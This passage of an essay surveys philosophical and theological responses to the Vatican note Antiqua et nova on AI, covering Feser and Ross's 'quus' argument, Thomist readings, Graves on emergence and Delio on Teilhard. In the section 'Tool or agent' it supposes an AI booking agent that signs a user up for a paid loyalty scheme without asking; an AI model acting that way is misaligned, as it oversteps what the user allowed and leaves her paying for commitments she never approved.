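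Feser answers this with an example from the philosopher John Haldane. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, so whatever causes one idea also causes the other. But having three sides and having three angles are different ideas, and it takes some geometry to see that they always go together. A materialist could reply that people build these ideas out of smaller ones, *side* and *angle*, which do have different causes. Haldane thinks the problem would recur, because people can think about any object or property in indefinitely many ways.

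Robert Pasnau, a historian of medieval philosophy, accuses Aquinas of a simpler mistake, which he calls the content fallacy. A thought about a red car is not red, so a thought about something universal and immaterial need not be universal or immaterial either. Feser replies that the argument is about the thought as well as its object. He says that the form of a triangle and the girl's thought both apply to every triangle, and that neither could if it were material. This is a better argument than the one Pasnau attacks, but it may use "applies" in two senses. The form applies to a triangle because the triangle has that form, while a thought applies to a triangle by being true of it. One could grant that nothing material applies to every triangle in the first sense and still ask why nothing material could in the second.

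Kowalczyk, the Jesuit, separated people from machines by intentionality, but Feser thinks matter alone can produce some forms of it, such as a dog's hunger being directed at its dinner. He treats pains and sensations of colour as bodily too. He reserves immateriality for the ability to form concepts, combine them in judgements and reason from them. So if Olah's team one day showed that a language model really feels fear, Feser's argument would put the model on the same level as a dog.

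### Adding and quadding

The more rigorous version of the argument comes from the late American philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. It depends on thoughts being definite, and not on their being universal. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, puts it in three lines:

1. Whenever people think formally, their thinking is determinate.
2. Physical processes are never determinate.
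3. So formal thinking cannot be a physical process.

Formal thinking here means things like adding, squaring and drawing a valid inference. To call it determinate is to say that there is a fact about which of these a person is doing. The second premise sounds odd, since a calculator seems as definite as anything could be. Ross defends it with a puzzle by the logician Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus":

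x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose the girl has never added a number as high as 57. Her teacher sets 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, in which case she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both readings. Her memories do not help, because the sceptic can ask what she meant by whatever words went through her mind. Picking someone who has done bigger sums does not help either, since everybody has some number above which they have never added.

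A calculator has the same problem. If one that has always given the right answers prints 5 for a very large sum tomorrow, it may have broken, or it may have been quadding all along with a higher cut-off. According to Kripke, the circuits don't determine which, because a malfunction is a departure from the program, and the question is which program the machine is running. People settle it by asking the machine's designer.

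That last resort is weaker for a language model. Its routine for adding came from training on text, not from a programmer, so its engineers can report what they trained it to do but not which function they intended for each part. A follower of Ross would conclude that nothing determines whether the model is adding at all, however many sums it gets right.

Kripke originally aimed his puzzle at people, so it seems to apply to the girl too. Feser answers that nobody can consistently deny the first premise. If people never really add or infer, then mathematics and logic are not the bodies of knowledge they appear to be, and the sciences that rely on them are undermined too. The sceptic's own argument would not be valid either. Worse, to deny that anyone ever adds, the sceptic has to know what adding is, and that is already a determinate thought.

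Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. The philosopher Brian Leftow suggests that the brain and its surroundings together might fix the meaning of a thought. Feser answers that this only makes a bigger calculator, which raises the same question. Peter Dillard objects that an and-gate, a circuit that gives an output only when both its inputs are on, differs determinately from an or-gate. Feser replies that the circuit might always be a faulty version of something else, and that only the designer's intention rules this out. Dillard also thinks that Kripke's puzzle is about what observers can know, not what is the case. Feser can point to Kripke, who wrote that even an all-knowing God could not find the fact that makes the function plus. Dillard returned to the argument in *Ross revisited* (2014), and Feser answered three further objections in 2017.

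Kripke's puzzle is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to explain meaning in physical terms, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution. But the Thomist solution also leaves much unexplained. Feser says that a concept is a sign that is nothing but its meaning, so the sceptic cannot go on to ask what it means. Kripke had considered a mental state like this and called it "completely mysterious". Feser replies that a mystery is better than a contradiction, which is fair, but this doesn't explain how an immaterial mind means plus and not quus. A materialist might equally say that something in the brain must do it and that nobody yet knows what. Feser would object that he has shown that nothing physical *could*, so the dispute depends on whether the puzzle really shows that.

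### Symbols, meanings and magicians

Feser's view of AI is best known from a shorter and more combative piece, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. In it, Feser (2026) answers four academics who had argued in Nature that AI already has such intelligence. He does not mention *Antiqua et nova*, but he reaches the same conclusion as its paragraph 12.

After criticising the Nature article's definition of intelligence, he defines it as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. These abilities are the last three steps of the geometry lesson (abstraction, judgement and reasoning). In his view, skill in mathematics, language and science results from intelligence but does not constitute it, so an infant or a person with brain damage may lack these skills and still have the nature that gives rise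 to them.

He then argues that nothing in a computer meets this definition. An algorithm responds to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, or in Searle's terms, to syntax and not semantics. For example, people usually write the letters "love" when they have the concept of love in mind. Because form and meaning go together so often, a program that tracks only the letters can produce sentences that a person might have written. The match is imperfect, and Feser says this is why AI programs sometimes make mistakes that show they do not understand. More data or a better algorithm may fix a particular mistake, but he thinks this only makes the simulation more convincing.

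Feser compares AI to stage magic. The American magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion, and everyone knows that such methods cannot produce real magic, however astonishing the show. Even if real magic existed, they would not be doing it. In the same way, he says, people know how AI works and so know that it only simulates intelligence. He calls this a conceptual point about the machine's methods, not a hypothesis competing with others to explain the evidence.

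Feser describes those methods in more detail in an earlier post, which the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor quotes at length and with approval in Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* (2019). Computers work, Feser says, because engineers have found physical causes that parallel logical relations. In an and-gate, for instance, current flows out when current flows in at both inputs, just as "A and B" is true when A and B are both true. One could build the same thing from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of rods and wheels. Apart from what its designers intend, Feser says, it would be "just a bunch of sticks moving around". He sees no more intelligence in a computer's wires than in a toaster's. In his view, the people who built the computer and the people who read its output did the thinking, as with logical symbols on scrap paper.

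### Whether the argument begs the question

Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* reprints the 2026 essay. The first reader to comment on it accused Feser of the fault he finds in the Nature authors. The reader says Feser offers no evidence that AI merely simulates intelligence and no way to tell a very good simulation from the real thing, and adds that people make mistakes too.

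The remark about tripping up is right, but Feser doesn't need it. If perfect performance would not show that a machine understands, then poor performance cannot show that it doesn't. Under his original post, one commenter asked him to name any behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never manage, but the essay names none. Another reader replied that behaviour is irrelevant. That is consistent, but it means that no future achievement or failure of AI could count for or against the view.

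The magician analogy does beg the question. People know that sleight of hand is not magic because magic is, by definition, what ordinary physical means cannot do, but nobody starts by defining intelligence that way. Calling the machine's methods the wrong type assumes that understanding requires more than physical means, which the Nature piece denies. A reader who has only the 2026 essay can fairly object to this assumption.

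But Feser argues independently for the missing premise in the 2013 paper, and the essay refers readers to a fuller treatment in chapter 9 of his book *Immortal Souls*. If concepts are universal and determinate in a way that nothing physical can be, then understanding requires more than physical means, and the magician analogy is a fair illustration. The analogy adds no support of its own, so a reader who doesn't follow the quus argument probably shouldn't be convinced by the magicians alone.

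### The objection from neurons

Under Feser's post, a reader shared a comment on the essay that they had asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, to write. It raised a different objection, that neurons do not respond to meanings either. They take in electrical and chemical signals and pass others on, and no neuron grasps the thought it helps to produce. Yet Aquinas says that the human intellect cannot work without the images that the brain supplies. According to the objection, if an immaterial intellect can use one mechanism that does not grasp meanings, it is not clear why it could not use another made of silicon.

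A commenter who described himself as a neuroscientist replied that this is the Thomist's own point. Thomists believe in an immaterial intellect because no part of the body, described physically, works with meanings, so they have not overlooked the brain. But if neurons don't work with meanings any more than chips do, the symbol-and-meaning argument cannot use that lack to separate people from machines. The difference has to be something else that people have and machines lack.

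The commenter's second reply tries to supply this difference. He says the soul is the form of the body and makes a human being one thing, rather than being a user who operates a biological computer. A computer, on his account, is an artefact, a collection of parts that somebody has arranged for a purpose, and it has no such inner unity. He compares asking why silicon could not serve an intellect to asking why a realistic painting of a fireplace does not heat the room, where the problem is not the choice of canvas as a material. Feser relied on the same distinction in 2013, when he said that a computer's functions come from outside and are not part of its nature.

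The Thomist case against machines therefore needs two premises. The famous one comes from Ross's argument, which shows at most that whatever understands is not purely physical. People know that they understand, so they can conclude that they have an immaterial intellect. A Thomist could in principle conclude the same about a machine that seems to understand, so the case also needs the premise that an artefact never has a form of the right kind. Several of Feser's readers noticed that the first premise was not enough. Some thought God could give a rational soul to a suitably built machine. Another replied that the machine would then have become a new substance and would no longer be an artefact. This reply preserves the second premise but leaves open how anyone would know that the change had happened, since on this view neither behaviour nor physical inspection could reveal it.

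One reader then had Claude write a defence of Feser, which was as fluent as its attack. In it, Claude wrote that a real intellect "is moved by reasons", whereas Claude was moved by a prompt. Some in the discussion were pleased to read this as a confession. But barristers and school debaters also argue whichever side they are given, so Claude's arguing both sides is weak evidence that it lacks an intellect.

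### Thomists on the note itself

Thomists seem to have written more about AI in general than about *Antiqua et nova*. For example, the Thomistic Institute helped choose AI as the theme of a 2025 conference that drew on Augustine and Aquinas, according to the Gibbons Institute's *The Future of Personhood and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The clearest Thomist reading of the note is Catholic Insight's *Nova et Vetera*, by Mike Schramm, who teaches theology and philosophy at a high school and at Viterbo University in the United States.

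Schramm approves of the note. He thinks that practical questions about AI depend on older ones about what intelligence is and how the intellect belongs to the soul and the soul to the body, and he is pleased that the dicasteries begin there. To explain the soul as the form of the body, he says that three-sidedness shapes a triangle rather than being located somewhere inside it. He also welcomes the warning in paragraph 35 about the word "intelligence", because he regards AI as thinking only in a metaphorical sense. He compares what it does to a person doing a familiar task on autopilot. He says that people who make mistakes while working this way recognise it as a defect, but that when AI does it, "it is an achievement".

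Schramm supports the note's claim about the whole person (26) with Aquinas's article on the four inner senses, which the dicasteries do not cite. On his reading, information becomes intelligence when these powers combine it, so that someone knows that the meowing thing is a cat. This is a surprising argument for a Thomist, because the inner senses are bodily and a dog can also connect the meow with the fur. Knowing *what* a cat is belongs to the intellect, and Schramm says little about abstraction and nothing about why it should be immaterial. His defence is therefore closer to the argument from the body than to Feser's.

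No Thomist appears to have published the complaint that the dicasteries concede too much to machines and say too little about the immaterial intellect, though both criticisms follow from the Thomist position and have some basis in the text.

The first concerns wording. In paragraph 3, the Vatican departments describe AI as designed "to learn and make certain choices autonomously", with no quotation marks around "learn" or "choices". They put "learn" in quotation marks in paragraph 31, but write in paragraph 45 of models "increasingly capable of independent learning". Yet in paragraph 59 they blame practitioners for using language that blurs the line between human and machine. A Thomist could accept "learn", because Aquinas follows Aristotle in allowing that some animals can be taught. "Choices" is harder to excuse, because Aquinas holds in the *Summa* that choice takes a will guided by reason,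 which animals lack. He discusses a hound that follows a stag to a three-way fork, sniffs at two of the roads and then runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. He credits the reasoning to the God who made the hound, and compares the case to a clock, whose orderly movement comes from the clockmaker's mind.

The dicasteries partly answer this in paragraph 46, where they quote Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities" while human beings can also decide in their hearts. This treats machine choice as less than human choice, much as footnote 12 treats machine "thinking" as calculation. A strict Thomist would still prefer to say that the machine chooses nothing and that the people who built and use it do the choosing. The dicasteries come close to this view when they say that only a human being is truly a moral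 agent (39).

The second criticism is more serious. In the 35 paragraphs on intelligence, the English text uses the word "immaterial" once, to deny that the soul is "merely the immaterial 'part' of the person" (16). Footnote 16 quotes Aquinas on how people abstract from things, but the dicasteries omit his conclusion that no bodily organ could do this. They may not have wanted to suggest that the body is a shell for the mind. If so, the worry was unnecessary, because Thomists reject that picture as firmly as the dicasteries do. Feser (2017) writes that both bodily and non-bodily operations are essential to a human being, and that the intellect "cannot do much on its own".

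In footnote 10, the dicasteries say that even a future AGI would remain merely functional. Aquinas's conclusion would have given them a reason for this permanent limit, but they don't use it, and support the limit mainly with things that present machines lack. Using it, however, would also have committed the note to Ross's second premise, or something like it, and to the claim that no artefact can have an intellect. A reader who shares the dicasteries' worries about AI can accept much of what they say about bodies, friendship and illness without having an opinion on either.

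## Critics who say the note underrates machines

Some critics think *Antiqua et nova* underrates machines. Two of them respond to it at some length: Mark Graves, a computer scientist who also trained in theology, and Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian. They object that the note treats AI as a tool with a fixed nature, when AI is still developing and may become something else. Neither tries to prove that today's AI understands what it produces.

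### Graves on emergence

Graves has built AI systems for biotechnology, pharmaceutical and health care companies and is now a research fellow at an interfaith organisation. His article *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*, published by AI and Faith, expands a talk he gave to Jesuit colleges on the American West Coast on 18 February 2025, three weeks after the note came out.

He agrees with the dicasteries that human and artificial intelligence differ, and that behaving intelligently is not the same as being intelligent. But he thinks their picture of the person relies too much on ancient philosophy and early science. He would replace it with one based on emergence.

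A property is emergent when a whole has it and the parts do not, because of the way the parts interact. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Philosophers call this weak emergence, because someone who knew how each driver would react could in principle work out what the jam would do. Consciousness is the usual candidate for strong emergence, which would mean that nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts.

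Graves doesn't say which kind he means. He argues that if intelligence and agency emerge from systems that have some sort of body and act in the world, we should not dismiss an AI system's body as morally irrelevant just because it differs from ours. The dicasteries would reject that premise, at least for human beings, because the Catechism, which they cite on body and soul, teaches that God creates each soul directly.

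A defender of the note can accept emergence and still reject Graves's conclusion, because many emergent phenomena, such as traffic jams, do not think. Graves would have to show that understanding can emerge from computation in particular, and his article does not attempt this.

### Tool or agent

*Antiqua et Nova* calls AI "a tool, not a person" (59). Tornielli, defending the note, says it is therefore misleading to attribute human characteristics to AI. Graves replies that AI is an emergent phenomenon with "evolving forms of agency". He points to the AI agents that companies were releasing in 2025, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

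Suppose a woman asks one of these programs to book the cheapest flight to visit her mother. Members of the airline's loyalty scheme pay less, so the program signs her up without asking. "Tool" seems a poor word for a program that does this, since a hammer does nothing similar. But the goal was hers, and if she is charged a year of membership fees, she will want a refund from a company or a person, not from the program.

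Engineers call a program an agent if it selects its own steps towards a goal, while theologians usually use the word for someone who acts freely and can deserve blame. The dicasteries firmly deny that AI is an agent in the theologians' sense (39, 44), but they accept much of what the engineers mean. They write that AI can find solutions its programmers did not foresee (3, 8), that it sometimes follows paths nobody can reconstruct (45), and that people's control over it may diminish as it becomes better at learning independently. They insist only that its goals ultimately come from people.

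So Graves is right about the word "tool" but less so about the description that goes with it. A defender might add that Antiqua et Nova says in footnote 7 that it uses terms for AI's processes figuratively, not to anthropomorphise the machine. But the note means its worry about losing control literally, and people don't have that worry about ordinary tools such as hammers. It could have kept its view of moral responsibility and still told readers that AI is a very unusual tool.

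### Whether AI needs moral formation

Graves thinks AI needs "moral and spiritual guidance" as it becomes part of society, and that churches could help provide it. He thinks *Antiqua et Nova* explains what AI should not do better than it explains what AI could do, and that this leaves people less prepared to steer AI.

Something can receive moral guidance without being a moral agent. A guide dog, for example, learns to disobey if its owner tells it to step in front of a car. Nobody holds the dog morally responsible, but a trainer who left out this lesson would be doing a bad job. Engineers can similarly train a model to refuse to help somebody cheat a pensioner, and a church could advise them on that training, whether or not the model has any moral awareness.

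Antiqua et Nova leaves room for this kind of training. It says that technological products reflect the worldview of the people who make and use them (41), and it asks how to ensure that AI systems are "ordered for the good of people" (45). However, it discusses mainly the duties of designers, users and regulators, and says very little about what engineers should train a machine to do. Graves has found a gap that the dicasteries could fill without changing their account of intelligence.

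Graves goes further when he says that people must address AI's moral agency "as it occurs". That conflicts with paragraph 44, where the dicasteries say that full moral causality belongs only to personal agents. He says he still wants to hold human beings responsible, but he doesn't explain how to divide the responsibility, so Leo's later worry about obscuring responsibility applies to his view too.

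### What passing an examination shows

Graves writes that AI can pass the bar exam and medical exams, can solve mathematics problems that few people can, and has contributed to a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The 2024 prize went partly to the makers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Graves also includes a summary of *Antiqua et nova* written by ChatGPT, and he thinks the summary is as good as a typical religious studies undergraduate's.

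The dicasteries already grant that machines perform well, which is the best reply to readers who take all this as evidence that the note underestimates how much machines understand. They write that AI's speed and skill often rival or surpass those of people (3), that it can do better than people in many fields (9), and that its capacities are "seemingly limitless" (33). Passing an exam shows performance, and they deny only that performance is the same as thinking (12).

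There is good reason to treat exams given to machines with caution. A medical school can use a few hours of questions to judge whether a student will make a safe doctor because people who can answer them can usually do much else, such as noticing that a patient's symptoms don't quite fit the textbook. A program learns differently, so it might answer the questions without having the other abilities.

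The defender's reply shows less than it may seem to. Exam results do count against the view that AI only looks up stored answers, since a new mathematics problem has no stored answer. A defender also still needs another reason to deny that the machine understands, such as the argument from the body or from the immaterial intellect.

ChatGPT's summary is weaker evidence than the exams. In an endnote, Graves says he removed plausible material from the summary that was not in the note, including a persistent claim that the dicasteries consider AI beneficial to the arts. The good summary does not settle whether ChatGPT understood the note, and neither do the inventions, since students who understand a text also misremember it.

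Graves concludes from his list that AI is capable enough to need moral guidance, not that it understands. He concedes that it may not meet the classic definition of rationality. His conclusion could be true even if AI understands nothing.

### AI's body

Graves says an AI system's hardware, software, computational processes and interactions with society correspond well to the physical, biological, mental and social processes that make up human embodiment, "even if incompletely developed". Robots, self-driving cars and internet-connected devices interact with the physical world even more.

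The dicasteries write that AI lacks "a physical body" (31). Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because data centres are physical. The dicasteries themselves write in paragraph 96 that the cloud relies on "physical machines, cables, and energy". They presumably mean a living body, since in paragraph 31 they contrast AI with people shaped by "lived experiences in the flesh". A server does not get hungry, and it isn't hurt when a technician removes a drive. Graves's comparison shows that AI has physical parts that act on the world, but not that anything matters to it. Whether a robot's experience could make up some of the difference is partly a technical question.

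Graves's paragraph references are mostly correct. The dicasteries do contrast intelligence as a faculty with intelligence understood functionally (10), and they do say that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment (32). But he cites paragraphs 16 and 17, which are about human beings, for AI's lack of a body, which is discussed in 31 and 33. He also cites paragraph 30 for the phrase "logical-mathematical framework", which is in 31. Neither error affects his argument. He also reports the dicasteries as saying that AI lacks *biological* embodiment, which is easier to defend than what they wrote.

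### Relationships, truth and hidden labour

Graves asks who can call someone's meaningful relationship with an AI inauthentic if it is merely different and the person entered it knowingly. A hypothetical example is a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening, knowing that it is a program, and sleeps better because of the conversations.

Antiqua et Nova condemns using AI to deceive people (62), but a man who spends his evenings with a chatbot and knows what it is has not been deceived. The note also holds that human communication involves "mutual exchange" (57), and knowing what the chatbot is does not make it care about him. A defender of the note can accept that the evenings do him good and still say that they lack something a friend would provide.

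Graves's question does expose a problem with the word "authentic", which can sound like a judgement on the widower's feelings, though they are as real as anyone's. The dicasteries' practical concern is that people will replace human relationships with technology (63). The widower might stop ringing his daughter, for example, and that would be a loss whether or not his relationship with the chatbot is called authentic.

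Graves also points out that humanity has a "fraught relationship with truth" and that many people do not take care of the world. He concludes that people and AI both need moral guidance. The dicasteries could agree, because they are describing what people are capable of and meant for, not how well they live up to it. In paragraph 15, they say that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". Even someone who lies about a car he is selling uses that capacity, because he has to know what is wrong with the car to hide it.

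Finally, Graves says that the comparison between human and artificial intelligence seems to ignore "ghost workers", the people who label data and check AI's outputs out of users' sight. The dicasteries do say later that AI is "sustained through human labor" (105), but they never discuss how companies treat these workers. This is a fair criticism of the note's ethics, but it supports the dicasteries' argument about intelligence, because the more AI depends on hidden human work, the more it looks like a product of human intelligence (35).

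### Delio and Teilhard de Chardin

Delio (2025) makes the harsher critique in *Too little, too late*, an essay in the American newspaper National Catholic Reporter. She doubts that the Church has anything significant to offer on how people and AI are evolving together. She writes that the "AI train departed decades ago" without the Church on board.

Delio draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought that the whole universe evolves, not only living things, and that this evolution has a direction. In his view, matter becomes more complex and consciousness grows with that complexity, so a fish is more conscious than a bacterium, and a person more than a fish. He expected human minds to join in a layer of thought around the Earth, the *noosphere*, and finally to converge on God at what he called the Omega Point.

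His superiors did not let him publish these ideas. In 1962, seven years after his death, the Vatican's doctrinal office warned Catholics about errors in his works. Later popes were friendlier, and Francis cited him in *Laudato si'*.

Teilhard saw technology as a further stage of the process that produced brains, so Delio wants to ask how AI takes part in the process by which "matter, consciousness and love" become more complex and more united. She says the Vatican has no model of science and religion that could answer this. The note indeed does not discuss biological evolution, and its English text uses the word "evolutionary" only for a type of algorithm (8).

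But Delio does not separate what biologists have established from what Teilhard added. She writes that evolution "is not debatable", which is right, and then that complexity is its main driver, which most biologists would dispute. They explain evolution mainly by natural selection, which has no goal and often makes organisms simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had. One can accept evolutionary biology without expecting evolution to lead to conscious machines.

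Delio also disagrees with the dicasteries about God. She describes their framework as a "static divine", in which God is complete and creation needs protection from technology, and she prefers one in which God "achieves reality" through evolution. Antiqua et Nova rejects that idea in paragraph 24, quoting Saint Bonaventure's statement that God creates "not to increase his glory, but to show it forth". A Catholic who believes that God lacks nothing therefore has a reason to reject Delio's theology, regardless of their views on AI.

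### Shells, cells and a spectrum

Delio borrows an example from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who thought of the shells of clams and snails as a kind of technology. If a shell belongs to nature, Delio suggests, so does a skyscraper or a computer. The comparison may well show that technology is part of evolution, but it does not show that technology can be a mind. A clam's shell does not think. It is the product of a living thing, just as the dicasteries describe AI as a product of human intelligence (35).

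Her better argument draws on John Johnston, a scholar of artificial life, who says that scientists increasingly see nature itself as computational and that even living cells may follow computational rules. If so, the dicasteries cannot exclude AI from thinking just because it computes, since people are made of cells. A defender could answer that being able to describe something as computation does not mean that computing is all it does. Astronomers can calculate a planet's path, for example, even though the planet itself calculates nothing. That is a fair reply, but the dicasteries would then need to say what a living brain does beyond computing and why a machine could not do it.

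Delio uses the term "categorical fundamentalism" for the assumption that our present categories accurately capture every possible form of intelligence and consciousness. She would rather treat intelligence as a spectrum of capacities that different systems have in different forms. She accepts that the sharp line between human and machine intelligence serves "important ethical purposes", because it stops people from treating one another as information processors.

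The charge is partly unfair. The dicasteries call human intelligence "diverse, multifaceted, and complex" (57), and their tradition has always recognised minds other than human ones. They quote the early Christian writer Pseudo-Dionysius, who compares human thoughts with those of angels (footnote 34). But their tradition has no place for a mind that people have made, and Delio can reasonably ask how they know there could never be one.

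A spectrum would not prove Delio right, because AI might not be on it, just as a sound has no place on the spectrum of colours. She would need evidence that AI has some degree of the same thing people have, such as understanding, and she offers none.

She also suggests, citing the philosopher Henri Bergson, that nobody can say exactly where a human mind ends and the world begins. If so, a chatbot may be part of how a student thinks, as a notebook is, but it would not follow that either one thinks. The dicasteries already write that AI, like any tool, is "an extension of human power" (102), so they can treat it as both a tool and an extension of ourselves.

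One of Delio's sources also shows a weakness in footnote 9, where the dicasteries accuse posthumanists of treating the body as an obstacle. Delio quotes the posthumanist literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who wrote that for the posthuman there is no absolute boundary between bodily existence and computer simulation. But Hayles wrote her 1999 book largely to warn people against forgetting the body. The footnote therefore describes her badly, and on this point she is closer to the dicasteries than either they or Delio suggest.

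### Delio's quotations from the note

Most of the phrases that Delio presents as quotations from *Antiqua et nova* are in the note, but three do not appear anywhere in its 117 paragraphs.

| Words Delio quotes | In the note? | The passage, or the nearest to it |
|---|---|---|
| "can prove misleading" | Yes | 35, from Pope Francis |
| "drawing an overly close equivalence" | Yes | 34 |
| "the richness of corporeality, relationality" | Yes | 33 |
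| "computational logic" | Yes | 30 |
| "creative, spiritual, and moral dimensions" | No | "physical, emotional, social, moral, and spiritual dimensions of life" (32) |
| "pattern recognition" | No | AI analyses data "to identify patterns" (8) |
| "How do we protect human dignity from AI?" | No | "how AI can be understood within God's plan" (36) |

"Pattern recognition" is a fair paraphrase, but the phrase about dimensions is less fair. It omits the physical, emotional and social dimensions, which makes the dicasteries' view of intelligence look more purely spiritual than it is.

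Most importantly, Delio attributes to the dicasteries a question they don't ask. She uses it to show that they see technology only as a threat from outside, then offers her own question about AI's place in a cosmic process. But the dicasteries ask how AI fits into God's plan, which is much closer to her own question. They answer that people cooperate with God in perfecting creation (2, 37) and that technological progress is itself "part of God's plan" (117). She would probably still find this too cautious, because it treats AI as something people make rather than as a participant in that cooperation.

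Delio also criticises the Vatican for "anthropocentric design", but she attributes that phrase to separate AI guidelines, not to the note. Antiqua et Nova uses the related noun once, to reject the "distorted anthropocentrism" of people who treat the Earth as something to exploit (97).

Delio returned to Teilhard after the encyclical appeared. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, she is more generous to Leo than she was to the dicasteries. She says that he asks the right questions and praises him for refusing to treat AI as a neutral instrument. But she objects, much as she did before, that his answers depend on a metaphysics unsuited to an evolving world.

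### Few replies from AI researchers

Few AI researchers seem to have responded to *Antiqua et nova* by name, at least in English, and Graves's critique is the most substantial reply from someone with a technical background. The most detailed favourable reply is *Integral Intelligence* (Spranger, 2026), a blog post published the day before the encyclical came out. In it, Lukas Spranger, who calls himself a "Catholic AI expert", says the dicasteries understand the technology better than most secular commentators he has read.

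Spranger says that the newer "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, copy only the surface of reasoning and lack the direct grasp of truth beneath it, though he finds it tempting to see them as a mechanical copy of *ratio*. Graves could fairly object that Spranger gives no test for his claim.

In *Integral Intelligence*, Spranger also complains that people now describe themselves in terms borrowed from computing, saying that the mind "computes", insight is "search" and consciousness is "emergent". He thinks each description is useful up to a point, but that together they lead people to doubt any part of themselves that doesn't fit. Graves and Delio could answer that scientists discussed emergence in living things long before computers existed.

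Other technologists mentioned the note without assessing its theory of mind. Two days after its release, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted an excerpt on his blog, without comment, in which the note warns about making an idol of AI. Every's *The Vatican Has Some Thoughts on AI* (2025), a column in a technology newsletter, called most work on AI and the soul "laughably thin" but made an exception for the note.

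Better-known researchers, such as Olah and Marcus, have responded to Leo rather than to the note. According to Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, Leo's encyclical similarly says in passing that AI does not understand what it produces. Olah's remarks about models' internal states are perhaps the closest a leading researcher has come to questioning that claim.

Some people who work with AI hold a view like Delio's for reasons unrelated to Teilhard. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares the belief that human intelligence is special to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. The paper argues that we are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence, and should accept that they belong to the same basic category as our own, with many differences.

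Astronomers accepted that the Earth was a planet because they had evidence about how it and the other planets move, not out of modesty. The dicasteries would say that the corresponding evidence about minds is missing, because all anyone has observed so far is that AI can do many of the things people can do.

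## Protestant and Anglican responses

Protestants seem to have written much more about the encyclical than about *Antiqua et nova*. The Anglican C. A. Doyle and the Presbyterian Jonathan Barlow criticise how the note handles intelligence, Barlow in a few sentences of an essay on the encyclical. Others mention the note in passing. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters quotes one sentence from it, about human intelligence directing AI, and welcomes a later joint statement by Jews and Christians that expands on it. Hardy (2025), in *The Automatic Faith Project*, reports that Andy Brown, a Baptist pastor in Mississippi, agrees with the note that people must make the final decisions. Neither Peters nor Brown discusses the note's account of the mind.

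Church bodies have mostly issued their own statements on AI instead of responding to the note, and have focused more on what to do with AI than on what it is. In *AI: Christian Churches Respond*, Miranda Mobley (2025) surveyed the statements of American denominations and called the note the most comprehensive document from any Christian group, but she does not describe any Protestant church as replying to it. Two of the texts she lists predate the note: a 2023 resolution on AI by the Southern Baptist Convention and a 2024 report on technology by officials of the Presbyterian Church (USA). The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America published a report in December 2025, largely about regulation, bias and secrecy. The more conservative Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod ran a magazine series on how churches and families should use technology. In April 2026, according to The Baptist Paper, Southern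 Baptist leaders met to draft the Brentwood Statement, with advice for pastors on using AI in ministry.

### Doyle's charge

Doyle agrees with much of the note, including its claims that AI follows its algorithms without awareness and that it differs from human thought in kind, not just in degree. He also shares the dicasteries' worry about people who form emotional bonds with chatbots. But he thinks the dicasteries defend human intelligence when they should defend the whole person, who has a body, lives with other people and meets God in the sacraments.

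Doyle thinks this mistake is dangerous. If intelligence makes us human, he argues, "the logical next step is to measure humanity by cognitive ability". He says people have already used this reasoning against the neurodivergent, the disabled, foreigners and the elderly. A hospital that accepted it might put a woman with a severe intellectual disability at the bottom of the transplant list. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently intelligent machine could claim to be a person.

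Doyle supports his case with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's theory of the divided brain. As Doyle presents it, the left hemisphere deals in abstractions and is satisfied when AI speaks and responds, while the right perceives presence and knows that nobody is there. The theory illustrates his view vividly but isn't evidence for it, since people who befriend chatbots also have right hemispheres.

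### The Buffalo Statement

Doyle takes his alternative from *In the Image and Likeness of God* (2015), known as the Buffalo Statement, by the International Commission for Anglican-Orthodox Theological Dialogue. The dialogue began in 1973, and this was its fourth agreed text. The statement sets out what the Anglican and Orthodox theologians jointly believe about human beings and does not discuss AI. The commission planned a second part on practical questions such as the environment, marriage and medical ethics.

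The commission holds that a person's relationship with God, as Father, Son and Holy Spirit, is the most basic fact about that person. It reasons that since God is three persons who love one another, people reflect him in their own relationships. The commission describes body and soul as a single whole. It says that nobody's dignity depends on what they contribute to society, and that someone with a severely impaired body is still fully a person.

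All this suits Doyle's argument, but the commission still gives reason a place. It reports a traditional view that the image of God "primarily implies the inherent capacity for rationality, freedom, and self-governance". It also divides reason into two kinds with Greek names, *dianoia* (logical analysis) and *nous* (the mind's immediate discernment of truth and beauty). These are very close to the note's *ratio* and *intellectus*. The commission even uses a mental ability to distinguish people from other creatures when it says that animals "are not self-conscious persons". The contrast between the two documents is therefore much weaker than Doyle suggests.

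### Whether the note ties worth to intelligence

Doyle is also wrong about some of what the note contains. He says it pays too little attention to the body and to relationships, but each has its own heading. He says it doesn't frame its argument in terms of communion with the Trinity, but paragraph 19 traces human relationships to that communion. Paragraph 20 puts love above knowledge, citing St Paul's remark that a man who understood all mysteries but had no love would be nothing. Doyle also says Antiqua et Nova argues that AI cannot form relationships because it lacks consciousness, but the paragraphs on relationships (56–63) never mention consciousness and argue largely from the body and the need for mutual exchange.

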